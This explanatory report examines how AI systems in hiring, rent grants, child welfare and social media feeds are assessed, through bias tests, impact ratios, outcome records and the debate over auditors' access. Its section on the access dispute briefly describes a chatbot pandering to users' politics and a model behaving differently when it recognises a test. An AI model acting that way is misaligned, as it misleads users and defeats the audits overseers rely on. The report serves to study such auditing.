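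The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. But it declined to investigate why so few people complain, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because most of the test calls were misdirected.

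### Information the vendor does not provide

Organisations that accept the need for an assessment usually turn to the vendor first. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) draws on a study by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, which consulted more than 60 companies through a workshop, meetings and interviews. Many had trouble getting the information they needed from the firms that supplied their models and systems. Berrick does not say how many, and companies that attend workshops on AI governance are probably better prepared than most.

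Some suppliers refuse to share information for commercial reasons, but often the people asked don't have it. The customer's contact may be a salesperson or a lawyer who can't answer technical questions. The vendor may have built its product on another company's model and never received the details. Even the developer of a large model may know little about its training data because there is so much of it.

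Several companies said that suppliers had become more open, and some developers now publish documents describing how they tested a model. One company recommended reminding suppliers that the customer has legal obligations and that secrecy could damage the supplier's reputation. That probably works better for a bank than for a city rent office, since banking regulators expect banks to question their suppliers. Berrick also found that organisations may scrutinise well-known suppliers less closely. A good reputation may be a fair guide to a supplier's security, but it is little help in predicting how a fraud score will work on a new population.

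Any answers the customer does get can soon go out of date. The head of AI at a trading platform told Skouloudis and Venkatraman that his firm could not update all its models within seconds of a vendor changing its privacy settings.

Agencies are also responsible for some of the missing information. New York's prison department uses AI software to monitor prisoners' phone calls. The vendor explained to the Comptroller's auditors how it tries to limit bias, but the department does not measure the system's error rate, so it can't tell whether those efforts work. Staff could partly check this by listening to a random sample of flagged calls and counting the innocent ones. The Office for the Aging told the auditors that the vendor of its companion device was responsible for making sure the device gave accurate and appropriate responses, but the contract did not include this duty, and the office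 did not check the responses itself.

### Not knowing which harms to list

Many of the companies in Berrick's study also struggled to anticipate what could go wrong. A common formula defines risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. The rent office can judge severity fairly well, since everyone understands what losing a flat means. Likelihood is harder to judge because it depends on how people use the system, which can change after launch. A chatbot might rarely produce stereotypes in testing, but real users might ask it quite different questions. The company may not even be able to list the uses of a general-purpose model.

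Some harms also lack an agreed measure. "Fairness is context-dependent and can be subjective," an AI governance officer at an investment bank told Skouloudis and Venkatraman. Companies may respond by focusing on the risks they know best. Berrick found that many use impact assessments to look for risks to the business, such as a leak of its intellectual property. Such an assessment could miss the rent office's late payments.

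Evidence of a system's benefits can give false comfort about its risks. The Office for the Aging showed auditors satisfaction surveys reporting a 95 percent reduction in loneliness among people using the companion device. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show whether the device ever gave someone dangerous advice about medication. The state's guidance would not have helped the office much, since its AI policy in 2024 was eight pages long and contained two sentences on managing bias.

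To save work, some companies write a single assessment for several similar uses of AI. Berrick found little guidance on how similar the uses must be. Suppose the city used the same fraud software for rent grants and for small grants to street festivals. A six-week delay could cause a tenant to lose her home, while a festival might only have to change its date.

### Staff and money

New York's technology office expects agencies to assess their own systems. In June 2026 it removed a provision that would have required certain agencies, including the Labor Department, to assess theirs jointly with the office. The Labor Department uses a job-matching platform from Eightfold, which is being sued over its screening practices. When a state senator asked the technology office's director how his staff were managing such risks, the director replied that they were there to help but that the agencies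 "are responsible for taking the risk". The Labor Department told New York Focus that it had completed a risk assessment.

Agencies may not have the staff to assess AI systems. None of the four the Comptroller examined had trained employees on the risk of inaccurate or biased results, and none had periodically checked whether its AI systems were accurate. Companies have similar trouble. Skouloudis and Venkatraman count budget constraints among nine non-technical barriers to responsible use of AI. In Berrick's study, companies found it hard to assess every use because their products changed often. Staff who knew how to run privacy assessments did not always share that experience with the teams working on AI.

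The shortage looks worst in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for the auditing organisation Eticas, searched for independent audits and assessments of AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty published in the past decade. Researchers have identified 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, but often can't establish who runs them or whether they are still in use. The United Kingdom, by contrast, had 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024.

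The two main numbers are not directly comparable, because the audit count covers five regions and includes studies of commercial face-recognition services in India, while the 234 algorithms are all used by Latin American governments. The audit count also depends on what qualifies. A university laboratory in Chile has published summaries of more than a dozen assessments, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not class as independent audits. But a few dozen more cases would not close the gap between the two numbers.

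Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the gap to a lack of funding, not skill. They argue that auditors would appear if someone paid for audits, and point out that Brazil's national AI plan gives less than half of one percent of its roughly $4.25 billion to oversight. Eticas sells audits, so it would benefit if funders agreed. Its evidence that audits are affordable also comes from its own projects, which it describes as small and inexpensive without giving prices. Still, its completed projects show that audits are possible in places with limited data and institutional support.

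### No reward for finishing

Eticas assessed 13 systems in Africa, Asia and the Pacific with the German development agency GIZ. The developers cooperated and shared their code, training data and models. But a team that followed every recommendation received no certificate, no advantage in bidding for contracts and no better access to funding. Whether a team made the changes depended on its own commitment and resources.

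Under Local Law 144, finishing an assessment can leave an employer worse off. The maximum fine for a violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit showing that an employer's software favours one group could help someone bring one. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with unfavourable results. Nearly all the figures that remained public were favourable. Employers may have hidden the bad ones, though there are other possible explanations.

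Pressure inside a company can also discourage assessments. Berrick found that risk managers who warn that a use of AI is very risky may meet resistance, and that their leaders may ask them to find ways to manage the risk instead. At one Dutch financial technology company in Skouloudis and Venkatraman's study, managers receive a notification when their teams aren't using Microsoft's Copilot assistant enough.

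### Colorado's repeal

A legal duty gives organisations a reason to assess their AI systems whether or not they see a benefit. Colorado enacted such a duty in 2024, in what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The law covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, medical care and similar matters. Companies using these systems would have had to assess their impact every year and after certain changes.

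Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite reservations. Almost immediately he, the bill's sponsor Robert Rodriguez and the state's attorney general promised in a letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Legislators failed to agree on changes in 2025 and postponed the law until June 2026. Polis then convened a working group of technology companies and consumer advocates, whose recommendations shaped a new bill to replace it. He signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original duties would have applied.

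| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Every year and after certain changes | No duty |
| Risk management programme | Required | No duty |
| Care to avoid discrimination | Explicit duty | No explicit duty, but other discrimination laws apply |
| Notice to the people affected | Required | Required, with less detail |
| After an unfavourable decision | A way to challenge it | An explanation, correction of wrong data and, in some cases, human review |
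| Exemption for banks | Yes | No |

Business groups had argued that the 2024 law went too far and would hurt innovation and eliminate jobs, according to Axios' *Colorado lawmakers introduce new AI rules* (2026). The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026) reports that many in the technology industry also warned that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. In April 2026, the AI company xAI sued, claiming that parts of the law violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the federal Justice Department moved to join the case. Polis said the replacement would boost innovation, according to The Center Square's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation* (2026).

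Critics of the repeal thought it removed the most useful parts. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, calls the deleted duties important safety and testing requirements. It also objects that the new law exempts many likely users of the technology and doesn't let individuals sue. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, wanted more protections in the second. But he described the first as "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News, in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), that he may have been ahead of his time.

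Neither side could point to experience in Colorado, because no company there ever had to carry out an assessment under the law. The repeal is therefore evidence that businesses disliked the duty, but not that it was too expensive or would have prevented discrimination. The European Union has so far only postponed its own duty, so experience there may still show how much assessments cost and whether they prevent discrimination.

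Companies might keep testing their systems anyway. *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, notes that the new law divides liability for discrimination between developers and deployers according to their fault, and voids contracts that shift it from one to the other. Each would want proof that it had been careful. The new law also covers some organisations that the old one exempted, and probably systems that play a smaller part in a decision.

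Goodwin's argument is plausible, but it applies to testing, not publication. After the New York audit, DLA Piper advised employers to consider having lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, which generally protects such advice from disclosure in court. Fear of a lawsuit may lead companies to do more assessments while making those assessments harder for outsiders to see.

### Which remedies reach which barrier

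A language model can help assessors who don't know where to begin. Buçinca and colleagues (2023) built AHA!, a tool that drafts examples of harms before an organisation deploys a system. It pairs each group of people the system could affect with ways it could go wrong, and turns each pair into the beginning of a short story. Crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that follows. For the rent office, a story might begin with a tenant who needs a grant by Friday and a system that wrongly flags her application.

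Across five scenarios, this produced 4,113 potential harms. The crowd workers and the model together gave more varied answers than either did alone. Nine responsible AI professionals said the tool had surfaced harms and affected groups that they would probably have missed. But it produced more than 800 harms per scenario, far more than a busy housing officer will read, and reviewing such a long list may replace thinking about harms.

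Today's models could write better examples and sort them, but they still couldn't account for the rent office's six-week backlog unless someone gave them that information. The study also examined whether the harms were meaningful, not whether they later happened. A generated list is probably most useful as a check after staff have written their own.

A standard template can save an organisation from designing its own report. Bogucka and colleagues (2024) developed one with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, drawing on the EU AI Act and two widely used sets of guidance on managing AI. They tested it on an AI meeting assistant at a large technology company, and another 13 practitioners and experts judged that the finished report contained the information an impact assessment needs. The test was a favourable one because a company can easily describe a product when its own staff are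 there to answer questions. The template has a space for error rates, but the rent office would still need the vendor to supply them.

Neither tool gives an organisation a reason to start. Galdon Clavell and Magaard propose that funders and buyers create one by making independent evaluation a condition of their money. The project's budget would include the cost of the evaluation, and the contract, signed before anyone knew the results, would require their publication. This could overcome several barriers at once, since it would pay for the work, reward the developer for cooperating and give the assessor a right to information.

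The idea has worked in medicine. In 2005, medical journal editors made registering a clinical trial a condition of publishing its results, and registrations on the main US database tripled within two years. But researchers had few other ways to get recognition, while an AI vendor that dislikes one buyer's terms can often sell to another. A development bank that finances a national system has more leverage than a single city office. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder of AI in the regions they studied that imposes such a condition yet, so its effect on AI projects is untested.

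Conditions on purchases would also miss systems that organizations get without a new purchase. New Orleans got its police analytics platform for free, and the European financial firms found AI features switched on in software they already had. Buyers could address the second case by requiring in the original contract that vendors leave new AI features off until the buyer has assessed them.

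## Testing a system through its outputs

An assessor who can use a system or see its outputs can learn a good deal about it, even if the vendor explains nothing. This is called output testing or black-box testing. The rent office could submit invented applications and read the fraud scores, or compare the scores of real applicants from different ethnic groups. A social media feed's output depends on what a user did before, so researchers have to invent users along with their past activity.

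### Matched inputs

A matched-input test checks whether a single detail changes the output. To find out whether an applicant's surname affects her fraud score, the rent office could:

1. take a few hundred past applications and remove the names;
2. make two copies of each, one with a surname common in one ethnic group and one with a surname common in another, and leave everything else identical;
3. submit the copies in random order, along with some pairs that don't differ at all;
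4. count the pairs in which only one copy scored above 80, and note which one.

If surnames have no effect, these split pairs should divide about evenly between the two groups. The identical pairs show how much the score varies on its own.

Economists developed the method to study human employers. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 language models in a similar way. They wrote four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real American job postings, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in whether their name was distinctively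 Black or distinctively White. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone screen.

Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer cancel out, so the racial gap in percentage points is

gap = 100 × (b − c) / N

where N is the number of pairs, b is the number in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and c is the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is therefore 100 × 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points in favour of White names. A split as uneven as 953 to 443 would almost never happen by chance.

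None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, even after a correction for the number of models tested. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no detectable gap. An audit of a hiring tool can therefore go out of date as soon as the vendor switches to a newer model.

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training of the models caused the reversal, but they could not check this from yes-or-no answers. They also tested the models on their own, with only a short instruction. A commercial screening product adds its own instructions and filters, and a recruiter may overrule it, so the gap for job applicants could be larger or smaller.

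### How the design of a test changes its result

The same model can look fair or unfair depending on which output an assessor examines. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a short recommendation. All five estimated average salaries 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions. The suggested jobs differed much less, with slightly more management roles for men. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for phone screens. The two studies' sets of models only partly overlap, but an assessor who looked only at phone screens could easily miss a salary gap.

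Besides the name, the male and female versions differed in title, pronouns and phrases that people tend to use about men or women, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Keita and colleagues then separated these cues on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive phrases for the rest. Changing several cues together is realistic, since real résumés contain many, but it makes the cause harder to identify. The choice of cue can also reverse the direction of the measured bias, as Tonneau and colleagues found in an analysis of 14.8 million prompts cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026).

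The order in which candidates are listed can also affect the results. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and emergency medical care. They asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of applicants who differed by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference after correction. But being at the top of the list raised candidates by 0.11 places in the rankings, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

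Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias by adding known disparities to the rankings. When they added a disparity of 0.50 places, the method measured 0.48. It could not reliably detect added disparities of 0.10 or less, so it could have missed small biases. They also report a mistake in a side test. Rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants, but the Black and White names had appeared on different applications. The effect almost vanished when they compared Black and White names on the same applications.

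Assessors can use matched inputs to test finished products, and can vary details other than a person's identity. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool soon after its launch in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses when someone had played down the symptoms and in 8 of 240 when nobody had.

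The results on race were inconclusive. The tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0 percent of Black patients and 14.3 percent of White patients. This difference was not statistically significant, but there were so few errors that the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. A hospital could not safely conclude from these results that the tool treats the two groups equally.

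Comparing a matched pair of cases can show whether a system treats them differently, but not whether it treats both badly. To measure errors as well as differences, Ramaswamy and colleagues had three doctors decide the right advice for each case. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the tool did not send the patient to an emergency department. The 64 responses came from only four written cases, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned the same asthma attack. The study therefore shows a serious failure, but not how often the tool fails in emergencies generally.

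### Test accounts that imitate users

A recommendation feed responds to an account's history, so two users who open the same app at the same moment see different things. To test a feed, researchers create new accounts, often called sock puppets, that imitate users. They give the accounts the same settings, use each one to watch a chosen kind of content, and check that the feed has adapted. Then they record what the platform recommends and compare the results between accounts that watched different kinds of content.

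Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, tested TikTok's recommendations for 27 weeks, ending just after the election. Every week they opened 21 accounts that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. On the first day, they used nine accounts to watch up to 400 videos aligned with the Democrats and nine to watch up to 400 aligned with the Republicans. The other three started with no history. For the next six days, they used each account to watch its recommended videos in batches of ten, pausing for an hour between batches to avoid TikTok's bot detection. Three language models then classified the videos' transcripts by majority vote.

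Of the 567 runs, 323 were usable. TikTok shut down some accounts, and internet outages ruined other runs. The researchers also dropped pairs that had watched fewer than 150 recommended videos each, and compared equal numbers of videos within each pair. Republican accounts received about 11.8 percent more recommendations matching their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 percent more matching the opposing party.

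The greater popularity of Republican videos is unlikely to explain the skew toward them. Ibrahim and colleagues simulated feeds that followed likes, views, comments, shares or follower counts, and none produced as large a skew. They calculated that, to produce the skew, a hidden measure of popularity would have to differ between the parties' videos 98 times as much as likes did. These results do not show that anyone at TikTok intended the skew.

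The study later appeared in *Nature*, and the OECD added it to a public database of AI incidents under the headline *TikTok Algorithm Systematically Favored Republican Content During 2024 US Elections* (2026). The headline fairly describes what these accounts received, although only about 26 percent of the recommended videos had English transcripts. A check suggested that the rest had a similar political mix. The accounts also watched whatever came next, whereas real users skip, like and search, so the study can't show what a typical Republican or Democrat saw, let alone whether it changed anyone's vote.

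Other researchers have found ways to make test accounts more reliable. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) checked that the feeds of 25 accounts had taken on the intended political leaning before measuring anything. Playing a video would have influenced the feed, so the researchers requested the list of recommendations and closed the session before any video could play. They excluded accounts that still failed the check after retraining. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one run could not affect the next. It also ran the accounts on computers in the country, so the researchers did not have to fake a location.

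A platform can end such a test at any time. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok strengthened its bot detection in November and they had to stop.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Matched inputs and test accounts involve invented people. To find out how a system treats its real applicants, an assessor can compare selection rates:

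1. choose a decision and a period, such as invitations to interview in one year;
2. sort the applicants into groups, such as men and women;
3. divide the number selected in each group by the number who applied;
4. divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

The result of the last step is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The men's impact ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

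Under the four-fifths rule, an impact ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a selection procedure disadvantages a group. The rule comes from guidelines that United States federal agencies issued in 1978. The women in the example have a ratio of exactly 0.8, which would fall to 0.78 if one fewer were selected. The federal employment regulator has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", so a ratio on either side of 0.8 does not establish whether there was illegal discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum.

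The ratio can make the same gap look trivial or severe. A gap of 2.12 points, as with GPT-3.5-turbo, gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if the favoured group's selection rate is 50 percent, but 0.47 if that rate is 4 percent. The ratio also depends on whether it compares the people flagged or the people cleared. If the rent tool flags 6 percent of one ethnic group and 3 percent of another, it clears 94 and 97 percent. The ratio of those shares is 0.97, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, yet people in the first group are twice as likely to face the six-week delay.

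An impact ratio also doesn't identify the cause of a difference. If the rent tool gives higher scores to certain postcodes, and one ethnic group mostly lives in them, that group will have a worse selection rate. A matched test of surnames would find no difference, because changing the surname doesn't change the postcode. A low ratio might also reflect real differences in the applications. Using both methods would help the office tell whether the tool responds to the name or to something correlated with it.

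For tools that score candidates, Local Law 144 defines the selection rate as the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33.

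Some companies combine matched inputs with selection rates. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026), Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write résumés for 100 candidates and versions of those résumés that signalled traits such as age or disability. They checked whether each version stayed on the shortlist. Shortlisting remained within their limits for every trait, but measures of how far candidates moved in the rankings and how good the rankings were gave some borderline results. One was for the neutral résumés, which signalled no trait, so such measures partly reflect something other than bias.

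### What 116 hiring audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find that employers, vendors or auditors had published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

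The 53 percent figure needs some care because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. In an earlier sample of 13 reports, Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios, 96 percent of them above 0.8. That is about 30 ratios per report, so a typical report would contain about one low ratio. A small group's ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance. A single low ratio is a reason to investigate the tool, but it is weak evidence of discrimination.

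Problems with the data are harder to excuse. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few records of real use, and auditors did so in 16 percent of the reports. Some auditors invented the scores with a random number generator. In another case, the test data gave every group an identical selection rate. A job seeker can't learn from such figures how the tool would treat her.

Real records could mislead too, because the law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, and readers usually couldn't tell how much came from that employer. Employers choose different cut-off scores and hire for different jobs, so the pooled results may not reflect its own.

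Auditors didn't always calculate the ratio correctly. By definition it can't exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so ratios were often missing for Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

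### Applicants whose group is unknown

In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Many people decline to give this information, and the law excludes them from the ratios. In several audits, applicants whose race or sex was unknown far outnumbered the rest.

Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much the missing applicants could matter. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x other applicants are of unknown group. If k of the unknown applicants really belong to the group, and j of those were selected, the group's true selection rate is

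(s + j) / (n + k), where 0 ≤ j ≤ k ≤ x

The rate is lowest if all x belong to the group and none was selected, and highest if all x belong to it and every one was selected:

s / (n + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing each end by the highest group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 40 of a group's 100 known applicants were selected, another 50 applicants are of unknown group, and the highest group's selection rate is 0.5. The reported ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If all 50 unknown applicants belong to the first group and none were selected, its rate is 40/150 = 0.27, the lowest possible, and the ratio is 0.53. If all 50 belong to it and all were selected, its rate is 90/150 = 0.6, the highest possible, and the ratio is 1.2. The group could therefore be well below the four-fifths threshold or have the highest selection rate. In the second case, its ratio would become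 1 by definition, and the other group's would fall to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83.

These limits are approximate because they keep the highest group's rate fixed. If that group also had 100 known applicants, and some of the unknown applicants belonged to it, the ratio could fall slightly further, to 0.52.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied the method to the published audits and assumed the worst case for each group, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They admit that this case is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent.

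Auditors could narrow the range with data the employer already has, because it knows which applicants of unknown race it selected. Suppose it selected 20 of the 50. The ratio is lowest if the 30 it rejected all belong to the group and the 20 it selected do not, which makes the group's selection rate 40/130 and the ratio 0.62. The ratio is highest if the 20 it selected all belong to the group and the 30 it rejected do not, which makes the rate 60/120 and the ratio 1. The range shrinks from 0.53–1.2 to 0.62–1. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that the law require auditors to publish the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown.

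### The dispute over access

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can conclude from outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that rigorous audits also need access to a system's internals and information about how its developers built it. Auditors can find failures by testing outputs, but they can't prove that a system has none, because it can receive too many possible inputs to test them all. They have to guess which inputs to try and may miss rare failures.

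Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. An auditor could pose as a conservative and as a liberal in thousands of conversations and still miss the pandering. With access to the model's internal calculations, she could check whether they distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, she has stronger evidence that the model can't adapt its answers to a user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that techniques for reading a model's internals are imperfect. They also argue that auditors need training data and documentation to trace a problem to its source, and that developers who know the tests can adjust a model to pass them.

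Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the black box is largely a myth and that evaluation mostly requires "not access to model weights but attention to outcomes". They consider the most informative evidence about a deployed system to be what happened to the people it scored, flagged or advised. Companies rarely collect that evidence, and demanding the weights would not produce it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, offers a middle position. They regard output access as the minimum for a useful audit, because it provides direct evidence about the system itself, and ask when an auditor needs more. The answer depends on the question:

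| Question about the rent tool | Evidence that could answer it | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the surname usually change the score? | Scores for matched applications | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
| Did honest applicants lose their homes because of delays? | Records of what happened to them, and a comparison without the tool | Galdon Clavell and Magaard |
| Could an unusual application get an absurd score? | Outputs might reveal a case, but a thorough search needs internals | Casper and colleagues |
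| Why do applicants from one district score higher? | Training data, code and weights | Casper and colleagues |
| Did the vendor adjust the tool to pass known tests? | Internals, or tests the vendor can't anticipate | Casper and colleagues |

The two sides disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Casper and colleagues write mainly about the most advanced AI models, where a single rare failure could be very serious and users keep finding ways around the safeguards. Galdon Clavell and Magaard write about public systems that sort large numbers of people, where common errors probably cause most of the harm. Even so, they needed a child-welfare model's variables and training records to explain some findings from one of their own audits. Their argument is therefore stronger for finding out whether a system harms people than for finding out why.

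As in the rent office, the harm can also depend on what people do with the output. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of speech recognition software that makes more mistakes with speakers of African American English. If a court uses it for official transcripts, the harm depends largely on whether anyone corrects the errors before a judge relies on the record.

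Companies have an interest in the dispute. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, and gave input and output auditing as an example. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is plausible for the surname question, but input and output auditing would not answer the last three questions in the table well.

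The organisation that holds outcome records may supply unrepresentative data, deliberately or not. For example, a vendor could send an auditor records only from cities where its tool works well, or leave out applications that staff never finished processing. A model may also behave differently when it appears to recognise a test, so good test results don't guarantee good behaviour in use.

Auditors can reduce the first risk by choosing the sample themselves. In the rent office, an auditor could ask for a list of all application numbers, pick several hundred at random and request the full file for each. She could also compare the number of grants in the files with the city's bank payments. If the totals don't match, she should find out which applicants are missing before calculating any ratios.

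## Measuring what happened to people

An auditor with a complete set of files can match each output to what later happened to the person. In the rent office, she could find out which flagged applicants were honest, how long they waited for their grants and whether they kept their homes. These records can reveal errors that tests with invented applications would miss, but they don't show what would have happened without the tool.

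### A risk score for 3.9 million children

Between 2019 and 2020, the auditing organisation Eticas examined a national system in South America that scores children on the risk that their rights will be violated. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard summarise it without naming the country. The system combines 280 variables from seven government sources, including education and criminal records, and covers 3.9 million children. Every month it produces lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas that flag the 5 percent of children with the highest scores.

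Developers need a recorded event for such a model to predict, but no register contains every violation of a child's rights. They therefore have to use a proxy target, a recorded event that stands in for what users care about. The developers here chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. The auditors found that the model could predict this event better than the other four candidates, but that another candidate was closer to a violation of rights.

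Many children suffer severe violations without entering such a programme, because the programme is full, a judge decides against it or the agency never hears of them. In the training data, these children look the same as children who are safe. The model therefore tends to pick out children who resemble the agency's past cases, and can miss children similar to those the agency has overlooked.

### From 0.94 to 4 percent

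The model's headline performance figure, 0.94, is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later separated from the family has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who wasn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. A caseworker could easily misread 0.94 as meaning that the model is right 94 percent of the time.

Caseworkers don't compare pairs of children. They see alerts, and at the score that triggers an alert the model detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated. This happens to about 3 in every 1,000 children. For an imaginary 100,000 children, those figures give the following result:

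| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| **Total** | **300** | **99,700** | **100,000** |

Only 219 of the 5,000 alerts, about 4 percent, concern a child who is later separated, and the system misses 81 others. Even with a perfect model, most alerts would be wrong, because separations are rare and the system is set to flag one child in twenty. With 300 separations and 5,000 alerts, at most 6 percent of alerts could be right.

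Still, a random choice of 5,000 children would include only about 15 of the 300, and the model finds nearly 15 times as many. Whether that is good enough depends on what an alert leads to. If a caseworker phones to offer childcare, the other 4,781 families lose little, and some may be glad of the call. If the alert starts an investigation in which parents could lose their child, the false alerts are a serious harm. Some alerts counted as false may be correct, since a child can be in danger without entering the programme.

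Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the rarity of the event inflates the 0.94. The AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, because it compares one child who experienced the event with one who didn't. But nobody can work out the number of false alerts from it alone, so they are right that it misleads users. They recommended telling caseworkers about the 73 percent instead. That would discourage caseworkers from dismissing a child who has no alert, but they need the 4 percent as well, because a system that flagged every child would detect 100 percent.

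### Which children get alerts

The auditors also compared how often the model predicted high risk for different groups:

- Children with national citizenship were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction. Many migrant children lack a national identification number, so the records probably cover them poorly.
- Indigenous children got higher predictions than other children, although the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model.
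- Children with a relative who had passed through the protection agency were almost nine times as likely as others to get a high-risk prediction.
- Predicted risk rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell.

When the government announced the system, Eticas warned that it would work as a poverty detector, and Eticas believes the results on education and income confirm this. That may be right, but a difference in predictions is not necessarily an error. If the agency separates poor children from their families more often, an accurate model will predict more separations for them. But if the agency removes poor children more readily than rich children in the same situation, the model could be equally accurate for both groups and still repeat that unfairness.

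Another, much simpler defect was that the developers left 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, out of both the training data and the test data. The system still scores these children every month, so neither the 0.94 nor the 73 percent applies to them. An assessor without the code could find this kind of problem by asking which ages the training data covered and comparing them with the ages on the lists.

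### Cost in place of illness

An assessor can detect a bad proxy target if she has a second record that is closer to what users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) did this for a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost. When the researchers looked for signs of uncontrolled illness, they found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

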